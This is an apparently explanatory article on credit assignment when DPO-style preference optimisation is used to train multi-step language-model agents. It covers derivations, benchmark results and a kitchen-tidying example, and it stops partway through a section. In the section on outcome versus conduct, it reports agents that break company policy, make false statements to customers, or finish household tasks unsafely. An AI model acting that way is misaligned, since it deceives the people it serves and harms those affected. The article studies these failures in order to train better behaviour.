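# Credit assignment in preference optimisation for multi-step agents

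## Agents, trajectories and preference pairs

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a website, a code terminal or a simulated house, by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. One way to train it, called preference optimisation, is to take two attempts at the same task, mark the better one, and adjust the model to make similar behaviour more probable. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), was introduced in 2023 with tests on short texts such as summaries and single replies in a dialogue. An agent's attempt is longer and may run to dozens of actions, of which only two may explain why it was better or worse than another. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions made the difference.

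### The agent loop

Much work on agents follows a loop described in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes a few words of reasoning, and issues an action. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the text of a web page or a note that a drawer is empty. The action and observation are then added to the text the model reads before its next action. The reasoning changes only the text from which the model continues, not the environment.

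One action, with the reasoning before it and the observation after it, makes a step. The history at step $t$ is everything that precedes the agent's choice there:

$$h_t = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $u$ is the task instruction, each $a$ is an action together with its reasoning text, and each $o$ is an observation. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt. The environment also has a state, such as the contents of each cupboard or database row, but the agent sees only part of it. The agent therefore has to use the history as the state when choosing an action.

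The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after history $h$. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write the probability of a whole trajectory as the product of these choices over its $T$ steps:

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid u) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

In their data, expert trajectories averaged about 5 steps for online shopping, 10 for household chores and 14 for simulated science experiments. Agents now work for much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 steps. It cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged 64 steps and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

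### Imitation, and which tokens count

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example trajectories. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Lowering the loss makes the expert's action more probable after each history in the data.

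A trajectory alternates between text the agent wrote and text the environment returned, and only the agent's tokens enter the sum. Song and colleagues multiply each token's log-probability by 1 if it belongs to an action and by 0 otherwise. The model still receives the instruction and observations as context, but it is not trained to produce them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) gives a practical reason to use the same mask in reinforcement learning: without it, the size of the updates spikes whenever the environment returns something unexpected.

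The mask is a convention, and it may limit how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal sessions, once with the mask and once with observations included. The two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model then solved 4.5% and 4.4% of the terminal tasks in a test at the first attempt. After identical reinforcement learning, the masked version reached 5.6% and the other 7.2%. With 8 billion parameters, the masked version stayed ahead on single attempts but fell behind when each model had 16 tries. The preference losses below still count only the agent's actions.

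A simpler limitation of SFT is that its data contain only good actions, so the model doesn't learn which actions to avoid. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a household agent by imitation and asked it to put a peach on a dirty plate. The agent correctly wiped the plate first, but then placed the peach repeatedly and never declared the task finished.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

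A preference pair consists of two behaviours for the same task or the same history, one preferred ($\tau_w$, for "win") and one dispreferred ($\tau_l$, for "lose"). Such pairs can take little effort to make. Song and colleagues let the fine-tuned agent attempt each training task once and paired its failures with the expert's trajectories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes collecting data by having two agent programs attempt the same tasks many times, so that good solutions and natural mistakes arise under the same conditions.

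To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each behaviour a hidden score $r$, called its reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the two scores:

$$p(\tau_w \succ \tau_l \mid u) = \frac{\exp r(u,\tau_w)}{\exp r(u,\tau_w) + \exp r(u,\tau_l)} = \sigma\big(r(u,\tau_w) - r(u,\tau_l)\big)$$

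The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 0.88 with a lead of 2. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to both has no effect.

Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate model. They began from the same goal, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that goal has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

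$$r(u,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $Z(u)$ is a normalising constant. It would be very expensive to compute $Z(u)$, but it depends on the task alone, so it is the same for both members of a pair and cancels when one subtracts their scores. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

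$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,\tau_w,\tau_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l \mid u)} \right) \right]$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. A larger $\beta$ penalises drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ more heavily. Song and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in two of their environments and 0.5 in the third.

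For an agent it helps to write the loss step by step, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, did for sequences of tokens. The logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum, and the quantity that training increases, the margin $M$, becomes

$$M = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid h^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t \mid h^w_t)} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid h^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t \mid h^l_t)}$$

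with $T_w$ and $T_l$ the lengths of the two trajectories. The loss for one pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta M)$. In words, the margin is how much more the preferred behaviour has gained in log-probability than the dispreferred one, relative to the reference policy. When training begins the two policies are identical, so $M = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates, and pairs with a wide positive margin get almost none.

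The step-by-step derivation requires both trajectories to start from the same state, which a shared task normally ensures. It also requires each action to determine the next state with certainty. This second condition holds when a model adds a token to a text, but a person or a live website may respond differently to the same action. For many agents, the DPO loss is therefore a reasonable objective but lacks the exact guarantee it has for plain text.

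### One label for twelve steps

Suppose an agent tidies a kitchen in 12 steps. It finds a pair of earphones at step 4 and a letter at step 9, either of which may belong to someone. In the preferred trajectory, the agent asks about each item, and the owner comes to collect it. In the dispreferred trajectory, the agent throws both away. All other actions are the same, and the kitchen ends up tidy in both trajectories.

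| Steps | Actions in the two trajectories | Histories before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Same | Same |
| 4 | One agent asks, the other throws the earphones away | Same |
| 5–8 | Same | Different |
| 9 | One agent asks, the other throws the letter away | Different |
| 10–12 | Same | Different |

Steps 4 and 9 are decision points, where the choice of action affects which trajectory is preferred. The other ten are neutral steps. An earlier version of the case appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an office-cleaning robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the robot's choice as one between discarding an item and asking a human for permission.

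Let $d_t$ be the part of the margin that comes from step $t$, so that $M = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{12}$. The first three terms are zero because action and history both match. The preference is due entirely to steps 4 and 9, but the label applies to the sum. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 gives a loss of about 0.60, whichever steps it comes from. The agent could have reached that margin by becoming more likely to ask on both occasions ($d_4 = d_9 = 1$), or by learning to ask about earphones while learning nothing about letters ($d_4 = 2$, $d_9 = 0$). The whole margin could also come from step 11, if the agent has become more likely to wipe the table after a history in which it asked than after one in which it did not, while its behaviour at steps 4 and 9 is unchanged.

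Reinforcement learning from a single final reward has the same problem. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at step 3 of a failed attempt receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the preference version of this problem a "granularity mismatch" because the comparison covers a whole trajectory, while the choices that need correcting are much smaller.

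A large and varied set of pairs can reduce the ambiguity, because an action that repeatedly appears in dispreferred trajectories loses probability more consistently than one that appears in both preferred and dispreferred ones. The main approaches differ on how much data this takes and whether it is more efficient to find the decision points first.

### Preferences about outcome and about conduct

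In the kitchen example, both attempts succeed, unlike in most of the pairs researchers have used to train agents. A preference can be based on outcome, when one attempt failed or scored lower, or on conduct, when both attempts reached the goal but one did something wrong on the way.

The common test environments measure outcomes. In *ALFWorld*, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), an agent uses text commands to carry out six types of household task in simulated rooms, some of which the designers kept for testing. *WebShop*, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request and receives a score from 0 to 1 when it does the purchase. *GAIA*, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions for a general assistant. Most require web browsing or other tools, and each has one short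 answer that a program can check. In *τ-bench* (tau-bench), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy, and a program checks the final state of the database and looks for the required information in the agent's replies.

Pairs built from such scores do not separate good conduct from bad. Song and colleagues discard every pair in which both attempts succeed, so their training set would exclude the kitchen pair. The tau-bench paper acknowledges a retail case similar to the kitchen example, in which an agent can earn full reward after processing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires.

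The gap is large where researchers have measured it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that 27% to 78% of the recorded successes in three models' tau-bench runs involved a violation, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the customer. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a language model made most of these judgements and *J-tau* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tasks are impossible to solve even after revisions. On IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks with safety hazards, Lee and colleagues found that an agent without safety training completed 66% of the tasks but only 3% safely.

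The methods that can find the steps that matter depend on whether a preference concerns outcome or conduct. For an outcome, one can use rollouts, which means running the agent onward from a given step several times and counting how often it succeeds. If success becomes much rarer after a particular action, that action probably caused the failures. Rollouts don't help in the kitchen example because the agent finishes tidying equally often whether it asked about the earphones or threw them away. Identifying bad conduct requires a person, a written rule, or another model acting as judge.

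The reward could include such a check by subtracting points for each violation, and rollouts would then work again. A single score may still lose information. In an experiment in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an agent trained on one score per trajectory refused 79% of harmful tasks, while an agent trained on comparisons between trajectories refused 87%. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that two attempts can end in similar states even if one stopped early and the other stopped only after doing something unsafe. A score that penalises stopping late might remove this difference.

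Checking an agent's conduct for violations often also identifies the step at fault. A rule against touching a socket with wet hands applies to a single proposed action, so whoever enforces it knows immediately which action broke it. Other violations become apparent only at the end of the trajectory. If the kitchen is tidy but a tap is still running, the agent has made a mistake, but someone has to go back through the trajectory to find the step at which it should have turned the tap off.

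## The case for comparing whole trajectories

The simplest way to handle credit assignment is to compare complete attempts, apply the DPO loss to the whole margin, and rely on training with a large number of pairs to reveal which actions matter.

Outcome labels make whole trajectories easy to compare. A program checks the purchase, the database or the answer at the end, so nobody has to judge individual steps. The label is also fairly reliable, because the final result is usually what the developer cares about, while the value of a click at step 3 depends on everything the agent does afterwards. A person or model that scores single steps will sometimes get them wrong, and the agent then learns those errors. Even for preferences about conduct, it may be easier to see that one attempt was better than to say where the other went wrong.

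### Learning from failed attempts

The best-known version of this approach is exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which Song and colleagues introduced in early 2024. After the imitation stage, the agent is trained with DPO to prefer the expert's trajectories to its own failed ones. The improved agent can then repeat the same tasks to produce new failures for further training, although it stopped improving after one or two rounds.

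The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average rewards out of 100. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments in text. Its "new" tasks are variations on the familiar ones, such as boiling lead instead of water.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
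| SFT plus the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Adding successful trajectories to the imitation data helped much less than comparing them with failed ones. ETO also raised the WebShop scores of two other models by 4 to 6 points.

Song and colleagues also tried pairs of single actions. They let the agent follow the expert up to some step, choose its own action there and finish the task. They used the final reward to label either the expert's action or the agent's as better, and applied DPO to only those two actions. With the settings that had given 67.4 for whole trajectories, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, slightly below plain imitation, and a mixture of both kinds of pair reached 64.3. A single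 run to the end is weak evidence about one action, and Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were inaccurate. These results are therefore evidence only against step pairs with poor labels.

ETO needs a competent agent to start from. Without the imitation stage, training on the model's own better and worse attempts lowered its WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5. When the model first imitated its own successes, its score rose to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2.

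The same method works for mathematics with a code interpreter. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared whole multi-step solutions and labelled them only by checking the final answer. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

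### Step values inside a trajectory-level loss

These results show that training on whole trajectories works, but not that it gives credit to the right steps. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect that it does. Its derivation is for tokens, but the same algebra applies to an agent's steps in a deterministic environment.

Suppose each step earns a reward $r(h_t,a_t)$, which may be zero, and the preference depends on the total. Let $V^*(h)$ be the most that an agent can expect to earn from history $h$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the same quantity once the agent has committed to action $a$. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the value of the history it leads to:

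$$Q^*(h_t,a_t) = r(h_t,a_t) + V^*(h_{t+1})$$

The best policy starts from the reference policy and shifts probability towards actions with a higher $Q^*$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(h,a) - V^*(h)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and substituting the first equation gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = Q^*(h_t,a_t) - V^*(h_t) = r(h_t,a_t) + V^*(h_{t+1}) - V^*(h_t)$$

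The middle expression is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better or worse it is than what the best policy would expect to achieve from that history. When one adds up the right-hand side over a trajectory, each intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last step is zero, so only the first one is left:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t,a_t) - V^*(h_1)$$

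Both trajectories in a pair start from the same task, so subtracting their scores cancels $V^*(h_1)$ and leaves exactly the DPO margin, scaled by $\beta$. The ideal solution to a loss computed only on whole trajectories is therefore a policy whose log-probabilities contain a value for every step. At a neutral step, all actions have the same $Q^*$, so the advantage is zero and the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's probabilities. In the kitchen example, it would change only the agent's behaviour towards the earphones and the letter.

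Training may not find that solution. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any step-by-step reward, but they add that the data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones. Their evidence that training finds it in practice is qualitative. They trained a model with DPO on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts, then inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job title into a correct summary. The tokens with the errors had distinctly low scores, while the scores of the other tokens barely changed.

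In an unpredictable environment, the value of an action depends on the average over possible responses, and the sum acquires an extra term:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( V^*(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big] \Big)$$

This term measures how much better the environment's responses turned out than the agent could have expected. DPO ignores it, so an agent that searched carelessly and happened to find the right product gets credit for the search. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) raises this objection for dialogue, where the user's next question can be highly random. The mathematics experiments are a favourable case for DPO because a code interpreter usually gives the same output for the same program.

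### Preferences as sums of advantages

There is another way to avoid the luck term, which is to change the assumption about what a preference expresses. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that people compare the quality of the decisions, not the reward collected. They illustrate this with two short stretches of behaviour, neither of which reaches a goal. Both earn zero reward, but a person will prefer the one that moved towards the goal. Their model makes the probability of a preference depend on the summed advantages, $A^*$:

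$$p(\tau_w \succ \tau_l) = \sigma\!\left( \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^*(h^w_t,a^w_t) - \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^*(h^l_t,a^l_t) \right)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number up to 1, gives later steps less weight. If two steps at the same position have equal advantages, those advantages cancel, even if the actions look very different.

Hejna and colleagues then replace each advantage with a multiple of the policy's log-probability, so the policy can learn directly from the pairs. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) writes the method with a reference policy, which makes the advantage $\alpha \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to DPO's $\beta$. Without discounting, this again gives the DPO margin.

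The two derivations justify the same loss under different conditions. If a program labels trajectories by checking the outcome, luck affects the label, so the environment needs to be predictable. If a judge instead rates the decisions and disregards luck, the loss is justified however random the environment is. The kitchen preference fits the second case, because discarding someone's letter is a bad decision even if the owner never misses it.

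With unlimited pairs of this kind, Hejna and colleagues prove, their method recovers the best policy exactly.

### How credit separates across pairs

With limited data, what a model learns depends heavily on which pairs are compared. Suppose kitchen attempts differ in at most three choices: whether the agent asks about the earphones, whether it asks about the letter, and whether it wipes the table before or after sweeping the floor. The last choice is neutral. Let $E$, $L$ and $W$ be the amounts that asking about the earphones, asking about the letter and wiping first add to an attempt's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an attempt that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred in 88% of comparisons, and one that scores 4 points higher is preferred in 98%.

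| First attempt | Second attempt | First preferred | Implied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about earphones, wipes first | Discards earphones, wipes last | 88% | $E + W = 2$ |
| Asks about earphones, wipes last | Discards earphones, wipes first | 88% | $E - W = 2$ |
| Asks about both items | Discards both items | 98% | $E + L = 4$ |

The first two rows give $E = 2$ and $W = 0$, and the third then gives $L = 2$. Although the labels cover only whole attempts, the neutral choice gets no credit and each decision point gets its proper share, because wiping first sometimes accompanies the good choice and sometimes the bad one.

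If we remove the second row, every agent that asks about the earphones also wipes first. We then know only that $E + W = 2$. The scores could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, and a million more preference pairs of the same kind would not show which is right. A learner that starts with both scores at zero and adjusts them equally will stop at 1 and 1, giving half the credit to wiping first.

Hejna and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. They turn each pair into a list with a positive entry for each action in the preferred behaviour, a negative entry for each action in the other, and zeros elsewhere. These lists form the rows of a matrix, and any change to the policy's log-probabilities that the matrix maps to zero (a change in its null space) leaves the loss the same. Such changes nearly always exist when there are more possible actions and histories than comparisons, and some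 are harmful. For example, if the data compare only two of three available actions and favour each equally often, a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the third action even though it never occurred in the data.

More comparisons can help even when no new behaviour is recorded. When Hejna and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per segment in a fixed set of 5,000 recorded segments from simulated robot-arm tasks, performance improved on every task except one. However, their labels came from a fully trained agent's estimate of how good each action was, and a record of only success and failure would contain less information.

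The kitchen table also makes credit assignment look easier than it is, because it treats asking about the earphones as one choice with one score. For an agent, each history is a separate state, and two long attempts almost never share a state after they first differ. Credit can add up across pairs only if the model treats asking about the earphones after tidying the shelf much like asking after tidying the sofa. Language models generalise well in this way, which is probably why the approach works at all.

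In ETO's data, the preferred trajectory is almost always the expert's and the dispreferred one the agent's, so the expert's habits are associated with success whether or not they contribute to it. One such habit is the phrasing of GPT-4, which wrote much of the experts' reasoning text. The imitation stage teaches the agent to write in that style, which reduces the difference but probably doesn't remove it. Pairs in which the agent produced both trajectories don't have this problem.

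### How many pairs it takes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, offer the strongest theoretical support for outcome labels. They assume that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, and estimate those step rewards by fitting their sum to the observed totals. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate, then with high probability

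$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a given state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$. They extend the result to preference pairs and to DPO.

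To keep the error constant under this bound, $n$ must grow with the cube of $H$, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. The bound is an upper limit, and the $n$ actually needed may be far smaller. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies chains of reasoning that differ in one hidden faulty step and can't be told apart by their final answers. It finds that step labels need about 6.7 times fewer examples than outcome labels for 20 steps, and 21.7 times fewer for 100. The two results are compatible, since these ratios are well within the bound from Jia and colleagues.

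Coverage is the more serious difficulty for agents. The theorem is valuable because many trajectories may pass through the same state, so states are much easier to cover than whole trajectories. When the state is the entire history, the last state contains the whole trajectory and this advantage disappears. As with the kitchen pairs, the advantage returns only to the extent that the model treats different histories as alike.

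No amount of data will help if a step has no effect on the label. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that, with outcome labels alone, the only evidence about a step is how it changes the distribution of outcomes. If the program checks only that the kitchen is tidy, throwing away the letter doesn't change that distribution. Comparing whole trajectories can therefore teach good conduct only if the label depends on conduct.

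### Trajectories that visit different states

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, accept the comparison of whole trajectories but object to using the DPO loss for it. If one applies the original derivation at every step, the single constant $Z(u)$ gives way to a separate normalising constant $Z(h_t)$ for each history. The two trajectories have different histories after their first different action, so the following remains:

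$$\beta \sum_{t} \log Z(h^w_t) - \beta \sum_{t} \log Z(h^l_t)$$

Nobody can compute this quantity in practice. The objection seems to contradict the derivation in *From r to Q*, where each constant corresponds to a value $V^*(h_t)$ and these values cancel along the trajectory if the environment is deterministic. It therefore applies mainly to stochastic environments.

The alternative from Shi and colleagues, called DMPO, changes what the penalty restrains. Instead of keeping the policy close to the reference policy at each history, it keeps the occupancy measure close. The occupancy measure, $\rho^\pi(h,a)$, is the discounted frequency with which an agent following $\pi$ reaches history $h$ and takes action $a$ there. The best solution becomes

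$$\rho^{\pi^*}(h,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(h,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

with a single $Z$ for all histories. Each step now contributes an identical constant, but a trajectory of 14 steps still contributes more of them than one of 8. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's sum by its discounted length, after which the constants cancel.

The frequency of reaching a late step depends on all the actions before it, so an early action counts again in every later term. When one collects the terms, the loss looks like DPO with a weight on each step:

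$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1} - \gamma^{T}}{1 - \gamma^{T}}$$

The formula printed in the DMPO paper omits a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$ that the derivation produces and the paper's remarks about small $\gamma$ require. The first step has weight 1 and later steps have less. In the 12-step kitchen example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the earphones at step 4 get a weight of 0.62 and the letter at step 9 gets only 0.21, although they matter equally. DMPO distributes credit by position, which helps if mistakes tend to come early but doesn't identify which steps were mistakes.

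The experiments again used expert trajectories as the preferred ones. In a "noisy" setting, the dispreferred trajectories included attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words, which Shi and colleagues removed in a "clean" setting. With noisy data and Llama-2, DMPO scored higher than DPO on WebShop (66.6 against 64.1) and on new ScienceWorld tasks (58.4 against 57.6), but lower on familiar ALFWorld tasks (43.3 against 47.4). With clean data, DMPO scored about the same as ETO on WebShop (70.1 against 69.8) and higher on familiar ScienceWorld tasks (72.4 against 68.5).

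Cleaning the data made more difference than changing the loss. It raised DMPO's score on familiar ScienceWorld tasks from 61.9 to 72.4. The new loss helped most clearly when the noisy failures were long, because DPO's performance then dropped quickly while DMPO's held up. Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as a good approximation, and say that in general no loss can rigorously optimise the reinforcement-learning goal in changing multi-step environments.

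### Failures close to success

If the choice of dispreferred trajectories matters this much, we can try to generate better ones. In *Co-Evolving Agents*, Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's raw failures are often too easy to tell apart from expert trajectories. The model can then reduce the loss by making the few expert trajectories more probable, and it overfits to them without learning where the failures went wrong.

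The remedy is a second model, the failure agent. It trains with DPO on pairs of failures and learns to prefer the one with the higher reward, so that its attempts move closer to success. In one WebShop task, the customer wants a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. The ETO agent buys an early search result without checking that it is washable, for a reward of 0.50. The failure agent checks the material, size and price before it buys, but still gets something slightly wrong, for a reward of 0.75. The expert's trajectory has far fewer differences from this second failure than from the first, so comparing the two narrows down the decisions that could explain the preference without anyone having to identify them.

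The main agent then learns from three kinds of trajectory pair: expert trajectories against the main agent's own failures, expert trajectories against the failure agent's failures, and better failures against worse ones. The loss also includes an SFT anchor, an imitation term that stops preferred actions from losing probability.

On ScienceWorld, failures with a reward above 0.6 rose from 5.4% of attempts under ETO to 14.1% for the failure agent. Jung and colleagues report these average rewards:

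| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ETO | 63.0 | 65.6 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, with failure agent | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ETO | 65.7 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, with failure agent | 72.5 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 69.1 |

A control experiment replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained towards success, to test whether the extra model alone explained the gain. The WebShop score with Llama-2 fell to 62.8. Some of the gain may still come from the SFT anchor, which ETO lacks. The paper doesn't report a run without the anchor, although cutting its weight to a tenth did no harm.

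These gains are hard to compare across papers. ETO with Llama-2-7B scored 67.4 on WebShop in the original work, 69.8 in the DMPO paper and 63.0 here. On the new ScienceWorld tasks, the original ETO result of 65.0 is higher than the 62.0 that Jung and colleagues reached with their improved method. Differences in data and settings evidently affect scores as much as most of the improvements in this line of work, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

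### Sound steps in failed attempts

Critics of whole-trajectory comparison mostly object that the loss penalises the sound actions in a failed attempt along with the bad ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls this a misallocation of credit and says it lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, citing a measurement from work on a method called TGPO. *InT* (2026) adds that over hundreds of steps, the noise from wrongly rewarded and penalised steps can overwhelm the useful signal. Even *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which trains an agent with trajectory-level DPO, lists this as a limitation.

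A defender can reply that most of the penalties cancel. Of the ten neutral steps in the kitchen pair, the first three contribute nothing to the margin. Training lowers the probability of the other seven in the dispreferred trajectory and raises it in the preferred one, where the agent takes the same steps after a slightly different history. If the model treats the two histories alike, the probabilities of these steps change little overall.

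The reply is weaker for what happens after a mistake. Suppose the agent throws the letter away, notices, and correctly takes it back out of the bin. An expert who never discards the letter never has to retrieve it. In data like ETO's, such recoveries therefore occur almost only in dispreferred trajectories, so little offsets the penalty on them, and the agent may learn not to correct its errors. Pairs of failed attempts could provide preferred examples of recovery, if one attempt partly recovers and earns more reward than the other.

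Song and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in ETO. They build pairs as if the agent had gone wrong from its first action, when it may have started well. They suggest finding the first bad action, possibly with GPT-4, and having the expert continue from there. But this requires judging individual steps, which outcome labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

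## The case for a comparison at every step

An agent chooses one action at a time rather than a whole trajectory. Some researchers conclude that each choice should have its own preference pair, in which both options follow the same history. A sound action early in a failed attempt then need not be penalised for a later mistake.

Failed attempts contain many sound actions. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark 8,509 steps by tool-using agents as correct, neutral or incorrect. In customer-service tasks from a successor to tau-bench, 47% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 8% of the steps in successful attempts were incorrect.

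### Two meanings of "step-level"

Papers use the term "step-level" for two different comparisons. In a single-action contrast, the pair shares a history $h_t$ and contains only the next action, so the margin is

$$M_{\text{single}} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t \mid h_t)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t \mid h_t)}$$

In a remainder contrast, the pair also shares a history, but it contains everything from step $t$ to the end of each attempt:

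$$M_{\text{rem}} = \sum_{k=t}^{T_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_k \mid h^w_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_k \mid h^w_k)} - \sum_{k=t}^{T_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)}$$

In the kitchen example, a single-action contrast at step 9 compares only two actions, asking about the letter and throwing it away. A remainder contrast from step 9 also includes the neutral steps 10 to 12, which can still contribute to the margin.

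A remainder contrast from step 4 has the same margin as the original comparison of whole trajectories, since the first three steps contribute nothing. The only thing remainder contrasts add is therefore new data, including pairs that branch late, such as two attempts that both asked about the earphones and differ only from the letter onwards.

Single-action contrasts have a theoretical advantage. At the best policy, the scaled log-ratio of an action equals its advantage, $Q^*(h,a) - V^*(h)$. Both actions in the pair follow the same history, so $V^*$ cancels:

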